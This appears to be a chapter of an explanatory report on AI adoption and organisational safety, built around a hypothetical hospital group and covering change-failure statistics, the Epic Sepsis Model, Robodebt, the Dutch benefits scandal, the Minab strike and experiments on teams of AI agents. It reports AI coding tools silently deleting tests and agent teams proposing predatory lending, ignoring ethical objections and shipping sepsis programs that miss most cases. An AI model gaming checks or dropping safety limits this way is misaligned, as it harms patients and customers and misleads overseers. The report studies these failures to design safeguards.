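### Why any claim about AI needs a baseline

On 12 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services around the world. At its worst, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft blamed a technical error and ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents as the cause, according to RIA Novosti's *Microsoft рассказала о причинах сбоя в работе сервисов* (2026).

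*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) gives the company's fuller explanation. A software change that began rolling out in July contained a bug that caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's tests missed it because the test laboratories had a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines than the live service. In November the bug coincided with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and the gateway failed. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) adds that the company had encountered the bug before.

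Microsoft has a commercial interest in clearing AI of blame, and ruling out AI agents as the cause does not show who or what wrote the July change. Even so, large systems failed like this long before programmers used AI. An outage at Microsoft on 23 July 2026 had a different cause. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) reports that a faulty automated maintenance process removed network routes.

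As with drift, looking only at the failures is not enough. If the hospital's programmers make 1,000 changes a month and use AI for 600 of them, about six in ten incidents will involve an AI-assisted change even if AI makes no difference to the failure rate.

If eight of ten incidents involved AI, the failure rate would be 1.3 per cent for AI-assisted changes and 0.5 per cent for the others. This would be weak evidence that AI-assisted changes fail more often, because even if they were no more likely to fail, AI would be involved in eight or more of the ten incidents about one time in six. Programmers may also use AI for harder or easier changes than the ones they write themselves. The hospital should compare similar changes over a longer period, and record AI use for each change before anyone knows whether it failed.

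The check also has to count total failures, not only failures per change. If AI doubles the number of changes and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent, the hospital has twice as many incidents. Adopting AI would have caused the extra incidents, even though comparing individual AI-assisted changes with others would show no difference.

### Choosing among the remedies

Requiring more people to approve each change, the obvious response to a series of failures, uses up review capacity that is already short. If all 40 of the hospital's daily changes needed two reviews, the team would have 80 reviews to do and time for 50. If only the five most critical changes needed a second review, the team would have 45 to do, and the average time would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 days. A second review may also add little if both reviewers overlook the same things, or if each approves a part without checking the whole.

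Code approval also misses many causes of failure. In paddo's review of major outages over the past year, the immediate triggers were settings, data and automated processes rather than a programmer's change, although they often exposed an existing defect in the code. The hospital would also have to review changes to settings, such as a new threshold in the triage assistant.

Smaller changes are easier to understand, and easier to find and undo when they fail. They fit Tacho's explanation of the 2024 results, and Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, summarises DORA's 2025 advice as small changes, frequent saving of work and reliable rollback. But splitting changes can lengthen the queue. If the programmers halve each of their 40 daily changes and each half takes half as long to review, the average time for each falls from 0.1 to 0.05 days.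 But if two minutes of every review go to preparation, however small the change, each half takes 5.8 minutes instead of 4.8. The reviewers can then handle about 83 a day while 80 arrive, and the average time rises to about 0.36 days. The hospital should reduce that preparation before it asks for smaller changes.

Automated tests can run on every change without waiting for a reviewer and return faulty work to the programmer before a colleague spends time on it. But they cover only the conditions someone thought to include, as Microsoft's laboratories showed. If one AI model writes both the code and its tests, it may make the same mistake in both. Gene Kim, a software researcher who wrote the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, mentions AI tools silently deleting tests. The hospital should therefore require a separate review before anyone, human or AI, removes a test.

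Kim, who supports AI coding and has co-written a book on it, argues that faster coding requires faster feedback and software that teams can change independently. At Adidas, teams that had both reported productivity gains of 20 to 30 per cent from AI, while teams tied to a large central business system saw little or no benefit. The teams were not assigned their software or work at random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the calculation about dividing 200 changes among ten independent parts.

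Slowing releases by saving up changes for an occasional large one gives reviewers time, but it also puts many untried changes into use together. Kim recalls that software teams once released only about once a year, planned carefully, and still caused chaos. DORA's earlier research associated reliability with smaller, far more frequent releases. That research also relied on surveys, and it predates the current volume of AI-written code.

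The other meaning is a gradual release, in which a few users receive a change first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from faults that appear quickly. A gradual release would not have stopped the fault at Microsoft, which stayed hidden for over three months while the change was in use worldwide. A trial on a few users can also miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. Similarly, the traffic warning helped when five simulated drivers received it but caused congestion when all 20 did.

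Rollback limits the harm from faults that every earlier check has missed. The hospital should practise and time it, because a fault in the handover screen matters much less if the old version is back within five minutes. But rollback cannot recover a deleted record or make up for care that a patient missed while the screen was wrong. Changes that could have such consequences need human review before release, even if review delays them.

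Suppose the programmers' output rises to 60 changes a day. The hospital could let 25 low-risk changes, such as corrections to the wording of a staff page, go live after automated tests. Reviewers would read the other 35 and give five of them a second review because those five affect patient care directly. This adds up to 40 reviews a day, and the average time stays at 0.1 days.

Much depends on whether the 25 really are low-risk. The hospital should have someone examine a random sample of them each week and compare their failures with those of the reviewed changes. It also needs a rule for days when too many changes arrive, such as stopping programmers from starting new work once 20 changes are waiting and having them help with reviews instead. They would write less code on those days, but reviewers would not have to choose between letting the backlog grow and rushing each review.

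## Judging past failures of tools that spread through institutions

A hospital that reviews every change to its own software may still accept a supplier's AI tool with few questions, because other hospitals already use it. If those hospitals reasoned the same way, a weak tool can reach hundreds of hospitals before anyone tests it properly.

One hospital tool and three government programmes show how such failures happen. In each case, an assessor should ask what the worker and the tool were meant to do, whether they did it, and whether the failure would have happened even if they had.

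### Why wide use is weak evidence of safety

American hospitals get most of their predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic patient records. In a *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues, 79 per cent of hospitals had tools from that source, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Such a tool comes with software the hospital already runs, so nobody has to make a separate case for buying it. The supplier's settings are also the easiest to use.

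Healthcare Dive reports from the same study that only 61 per cent of hospitals had tested their models' accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. Hospitals have reported more testing since then. But Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local tests were more common at hospitals that had built their own models. Hospitals were therefore less likely to test the tools they shared with many others.

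Suppose a short local trial passes 70 per cent of safe tools and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, and a new tool is equally likely to be either. If ten hospitals each run their own trial and the tool passes all ten, the odds that it is safe are nearly 4,800 to 1. If only the first hospital runs a trial and the other nine copy its decision, the odds are 7 to 3. An eleventh hospital that only counts the adopters can't tell these two situations apart.

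Even ten separate passes may be weak evidence that a tool is safe if hospitals reject tools quietly. If 33 hospitals tried an unsafe tool, it would pass in about ten of them, and those ten might be the only ones the supplier mentions. The hospital group should ask a supplier's customers, including those who stopped using the tool, for their test results.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplied software to 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. The tool was meant to raise an alert before sepsis became obvious, so that a nurse or doctor could check the patient and start treatment sooner.

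Epic did not charge for the model. The health news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another supplier's sepsis model or one of their own. Even so, other hospitals could learn little about the model's accuracy from adoptions that came with a payment.

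Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

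This does not mean that the model was right 63 per cent of the time, as Tech Brew (2021) put it. The number of mistakes depends on the score that triggers an alert. With the threshold at 6, the model:

- flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis
- missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent
- flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

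Clinicians would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the model might have sped up. Over the study's ten and a half months, that averaged 22 flagged patients a day and about four useful alerts a week.

Epic's figures were higher largely because it defined success differently. It identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated the start of each case to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. But a model can do well on those terms by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, in which case its alert gives the doctor no new information. Epic also argued, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces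 false alarms, but raising the threshold also means missing more cases.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. A study of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A good result at one hospital was therefore a poor predictor of performance at the next, even when the test was sound.

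In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which customers can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems.

| Measure, lowest and highest of the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
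|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the threshold is set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, though at least 74 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Catching 60 per cent of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases.

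The 60 per cent figure also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. They made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42 per cent of all cases there. Clinicians may have recognised many of the cases it missed without help.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version for over five months at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The software stored its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the researchers could measure its accuracy before anyone relied on it. Under one common definition of sepsis and at one threshold, it identified 82 per cent of cases, and 11 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Hospitals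 could have tested the first version in the same way before they switched on its alerts. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025, nearly three years after its replacement came out.

The Epic Sepsis Model was mainly a component failure. The first version performed badly, and a proper local test would have shown this. Hundreds of hospitals used the same model and so shared its weaknesses, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture. These studies tested the tool rather than the human-AI pairs, and did not measure how many patients it helped or harmed. Epic pointed to Prisma Health, a health system where deaths from sepsis fell by 22 per cent after it began using the model. But hospitals that introduce a sepsis alert may improve other parts of their sepsis care at the same time, so fewer deaths would not prove that the alerts were accurate.

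### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments that began in 2015 and ran for about four years. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme as describing a rigid system of business rules. Robodebt did not use AI in the modern sense.

The scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system used income averaging, which divided the employer's figure evenly across the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

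Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and went on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their income of A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system counted A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights and demanded money back.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had compared these records for years, but its compliance officers used to investigate each mismatch before anyone demanded repayment. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how this changed.

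| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year, chosen as the likeliest overpayments | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
| Who established the facts | An officer, who checked the file and contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer | The person, who had to disprove the employer's figure online |
| Use of averaging | Limited, and often with the person's agreement | Automatic, unless the person supplied other evidence that the department accepted |

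At the old rate, officers would have needed 43 years to review that many cases. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. It asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 cases would have gone to averaging by default.

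In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. Law Society Journal reports no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time. But by February 2015, Human Services was telling ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

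The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal. It found that a second official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during a 2017 investigation. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised otherwise in 2019. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

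The Ombudsman's approval was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because it rested partly on what the department under investigation had chosen to disclose. Tribunals had meanwhile rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

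The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also criticised the dishonesty that had hidden the scheme's legal problems, and the watchdogs and tribunal that had failed to stop it.

Robodebt was a component failure because its pairs were unsafe from the start. The scheme replaced most of the officers' work in establishing debts with a calculation that was often wrong. Officers who followed the new instructions met the department's standard, but that standard was inadequate because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income.

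The concealment and weak oversight explain why the failure lasted so long. They do not change whether the pairs were safe, which an assessor could have found out by testing the system on someone who had worked for half the year. A test on people with steady wages would have missed the problem, because averaging gives the right answer for them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can receive a government benefit for childcare costs. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped many parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). People lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

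From 2013, the tax office also used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials were supposed to examine the highest-scoring applications and decide whether anything was wrong.

The scoring and the recovery rules caused different kinds of harm. Suppose an official and the model, working perfectly together, picked out only 100 families who had each made a real mistake of €200 in a benefit of €10,000. Together the families would owe €20,000, but under the strict rules the tax office could demand €1 million. A more accurate model would not have prevented this, and the strict recoveries began years before the tax office had the model.

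Each part of the state could point to another to justify the rules. The tax office said the law required full repayment. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019, which gave officials a reason to continue. Parliament had passed the law and could have changed it, but its members could take the court's rulings as a sign that parents had legal protection. The judges, however, thought the law gave them no choice, so their rulings did not independently confirm that the outcome was fair.

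Official findings became harsher over time. An early committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the tax office had acted within the law, according to DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020). In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, as DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports. A broader parliamentary inquiry followed in 2024 and concluded that the tax office had acted unlawfully, the courts had offered no protection, and both the cabinet and parliament had failed, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

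The scandal therefore included both kinds of failure. The false accusations of fraud and the use of nationality were component failures, because an adequate standard for officials and their tools would have ruled them out. The ruinous repayments for small mistakes were mostly a composition failure. A fair standard for one official and one tool would not require the official to refuse to demand the full amount, because refusing would have meant going against the tax office's instructions and the highest court.

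The number of victims is also uncertain. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources and internal documents, that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. If the report is right, considerably fewer parents were harmed than were compensated.

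### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

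The American military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines battlefield intelligence and helps staff choose targets. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its results by late October. Most public information about the causes comes from officials who spoke to the press.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage, gives the Pentagon investigators' account. The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

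The officials also said that staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven. Some expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. According to Erfan's summary, staffing cuts also contributed, and the military had greatly reduced its office for protecting civilians.

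If these accounts are right, the staff and the supplier disagreed about what the tool was for. The hospital's handover had the same weakness, because the emergency department and the ward each left the examination to the other. But the accounts do not show what Central Command's rules required, and the classification depends on those rules.

| What an investigation might find | Type of failure |
|---|---|
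| The rules required a member of staff to check recent images, and that person did not | Component |
| The rules relied on Maven to flag old intelligence, and it could not do so | Component, because the pair could not meet the standard |
| Staff and Maven met an adequate standard for their own task, but a separate team never passed on the correction from 2019 | Composition |

The third finding would be hard to establish because an investigator would have to show that the standard was adequate even though it allowed staff to approve a target on old information. One could argue that any adequate standard for choosing targets must include a check of recent images, especially since commercial ones were available. Under that stricter standard, the pairs were unsafe whatever happened to the analyst's note.

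It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. If the recommendation came from the old database entry, staff working without Maven could have made the same mistake, or they might have spent longer on each target and noticed the football pitch. To find out, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, how long staff spent on this target, and how often staff caught similar errors before they had Maven.

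David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Even if so, that person may not have had a real chance to correct the mistake. Someone who sees a recommendation without the date of the intelligence behind it can reject it only by looking for information elsewhere.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a review of intelligence related to the strike. AI's role remains unresolved until the Pentagon publishes its findings. The press accounts are detailed enough to justify checking how other users of such systems handle old data, but not to divide the blame among Maven, its users and the people who maintained the database.

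### Why cases that reach an inquiry are not a sample

The Epic Sepsis Model and Robodebt do not show that most failures of widely used tools are component failures, because they are not a random sample. Component failures may be more likely to attract an inquiry. A court can test an unlawful formula, but harm that builds up across several departments may never lead to a case against any one of them.

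Suppose 100 component failures and 100 composition failures occur, and inquiries follow 20 per cent of the component failures but only 5 per cent of the composition failures. The published record would then contain 20 component failures and five composition failures, so component failures would make up 80 per cent of known cases even though the two kinds were equally common. The record could also overrepresent composition failures, because organisations may quietly fix faulty tools, so that only the failures that got past every department become scandals.

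Investigators' findings also depend on what they were asked to investigate. The Australian anti-corruption commission had to decide whether six people had acted corruptly, and it reached a verdict on each. The 2024 Dutch inquiry had to examine how the government fought fraud and how this affected citizens, and it criticised all three branches of the state. If the two bodies had exchanged tasks, the Australian findings might have focused more on the system and the Dutch findings more on individuals.

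The first official finding may also be wrong. Someone who read only the Ombudsman's report in Australia or the Donner committee's in the Netherlands would have concluded that the authorities were acting lawfully. An assessor should check who supplied the evidence for a finding and whether they had a reason to withhold any.

As with drift, an estimate of how often shared tools fail has to include tools that caused no trouble. STAT's investigation covered a company with 20 algorithms, and the sepsis model became the best known because clinicians complained and researchers at one hospital had the records to test it. A fairer study would test all 20 at randomly selected hospitals, including hospitals that had stopped using them. The hospital group could do the same on a smaller scale by listing every AI tool it has bought or rejected over the past five years and testing a random few as thoroughly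 as the one that caused trouble.

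## Assigning responsibility for the whole organisation's safety

The hospital group now has many safeguards, including an alarm based on how often clinicians overrule the triage assistant. Suppose the alarm goes off one morning because the assistant has started rating sepsis as routine. The head of emergency medicine, the chief nurse, the IT manager and the supplier's support desk all receive a message. Each can think of a good reason for one of the others to deal with it. Ninety minutes later the assistant is still running, and clinicians have missed another 75 wrong ratings.

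The alarm worked, and nobody who received the message broke a rule. Similarly, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office, the courts and parliament could each say the others were responsible.

### Why people hold back when others could act

The classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility used a staged emergency. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had 72 students at New York University discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned having seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until the voice cut out after about two minutes. The real students could not hear how anyone else was reacting and knew only how many others seemed to be listening.

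| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. A lone bystander knows that any help must come from them, while one of five bystanders can suppose that somebody has already gone to help.

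Having more listeners also means having more people who might help. If n people each have a probability P of acting, and they decide independently, then:

probability that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

By the time the voice cut out, the victim's chance of getting help works out at 85 per cent with one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five. The extra listeners almost exactly offset each one's hesitation, but groups were slower to help. After 45 seconds, the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone listener and practically none from a group of five. One of the four people who received the hospital's alarm would probably have acted eventually too.

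Later research supports the effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that people were less likely to help when others were present (g = −0.35, about a third of a standard deviation), though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and among people who were not strangers. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which a man started to become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and looked dangerous, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

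In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. But those bystanders could see the danger and one another. A wrong urgency rating doesn't look like an emergency, so the hospital may have more in common with the intercom experiment.

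In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) studied why employees keep quiet about problems that many of them know about. According to Maryland Smith Research (2019), they surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. People were less willing to raise a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it, even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they expected it to make a difference. Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is most likely where colleagues get on well with their managers, because everyone can assume that someone else has already mentioned the problem. Managers in a friendly, open hospital could therefore still be unaware of a fault that half the staff have noticed.

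### Blame that falls on the nearest person

After an accident, responsibility that nobody took beforehand often falls on one individual. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made fatal mistakes, and much of the public discussion was about these.

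In the hospital group, every rating carries a clinician's name. If a patient with sepsis dies after a "routine" rating, the clinician who accepted it is easy to identify, but it is much harder to say who was responsible for records that took 90 seconds to load, or for an alarm that four people each left for the others to handle.

Elish's argument draws on a small number of well-known accidents, so it can't show how often blame is misplaced. Sometimes the nearest person does deserve the blame. The clinician who accepted every suggestion without opening the record could have done better, since colleagues with the same tool did. An investigator can distinguish deserved from misplaced blame by asking what the person could have noticed and changed in the time available.

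### Experiments on teams made only of AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. Researchers can run the same team of agents 30 times, with and without one in charge of safety, which nobody can do with a hospital. They can also test a model alone, then build a team from copies of it and see whether the team behaves as well. These experiments include no people, but they are the closest thing available to a controlled test of whether an organisation with safe parts is itself safe.

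In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting projects based on enforcement actions by American regulators, and two involved writing software. For the consulting projects, another model scored ethics against principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics.

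In one task, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues write in a summary of the research that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending. It suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

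Single agents refused more tasks than teams did, which raised their ethics scores, but these refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in scores on the consulting projects. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

The gap depended on the model and the task. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

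| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting projects | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Treatment policy for sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news recommender, the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams, so the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Shen and colleagues mostly found no gap with two GPT models, but this is only mildly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following instructions such as how to format an email.

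The transcripts suggest two reasons why teams did worse. First, the manager divided the work into narrow pieces, and any ethical limit the manager left out of an agent's instructions tended to disappear. Second, agents that raised concerns often had no influence. In the consulting teams, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

### The sepsis experiment

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the causes of the gap and tried to close it. In their main experiment, a team of one manager and eight coders wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The manager split the program into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders could see one another's files but not exchange messages. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole program. All the agents were Claude models, and the researchers ran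 most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test used 100 patient records, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody else. Staying within $1,000 meant treating no more than 14, so the program would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

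The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

A second task had the opposite result for Mythos Preview. Teams and single agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which half were misinformation, and misinformation attracted the most views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A manager could not have predicted how a model's teams would behave from the model's ability or its results on another task.

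#### What the teams failed to do

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in each run had:

1. tested the complete program on real data
2. noticed that it was harming patients
3. tried to fix the problem.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups goes along with something the groups do differently. If single agents catch more sepsis cases only because they test the complete program more often, the difference should disappear among runs in which somebody tested it. The analysis makes this kind of comparison for all three behaviours at once and averages the results over the five models.

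| Design | Advantage over an ordinary team, in points | Advantage after allowing for the three behaviours | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

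Most of the single agent's advantage was associated with the three behaviours, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. In the ordinary teams, each coder concentrated on one part of the program, and often nobody ran the whole program.

The researchers chose the team designs but not what the agents did within them. So the experiment shows that the designs caused the differences in safety, but it doesn't show that testing, noticing and fixing caused most of those differences. An agent that was more cautious for some other reason might both test the program and set it to treat more patients. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's final result, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

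The explanation is weaker for the news recommender. The three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the single agents' 12.4-point advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task. The transcripts from Shen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the news task. Single agents usually added fixed rules, such as excluding sensational headlines, while teams relied almost entirely on a language model's judgement.

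#### Why review failed and a safety lead helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of peer review, each with and without instructions to check the whole system's safety. In one, each coder had a separate reviewer, in another the coders reviewed one another, and in the third the manager reviewed everything. None of these reliably closed the gap. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either, nor did having coders take their concerns to the manager.

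One likely reason is that a reviewer reads one part of the program, but the danger appears only when all the parts run together. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without looking for conflicts. One agent had written a balanced way of ranking news articles, then approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make code authors check their own work less.

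The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any coder's files. The safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, described what the whole system had to do to be safe.

The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. That may be why it worked best when combined with a lead. With Mythos Preview, the combination raised the safety score by 84 points. Since no score can exceed 100 per cent, the ordinary teams must have caught at most 16 per cent of sepsis cases. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news recommender, although with Opus 4.6 it left a gap of 8 points.

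These gains cost money because the two goals conflicted, and a team that caught more sepsis cases generally spent more on treatment. A program that treated everyone would get a perfect safety score, at $4,000 per patient. The experiment therefore shows that a lead and a specification can make a team give more weight to safety. Whoever sets the goals has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the money.

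### When each agent works for a different person

The coders all worked on one program. People in a hospital more often pursue separate aims while sharing beds, staff and money. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies this situation by comparing teams in which each user has a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user.

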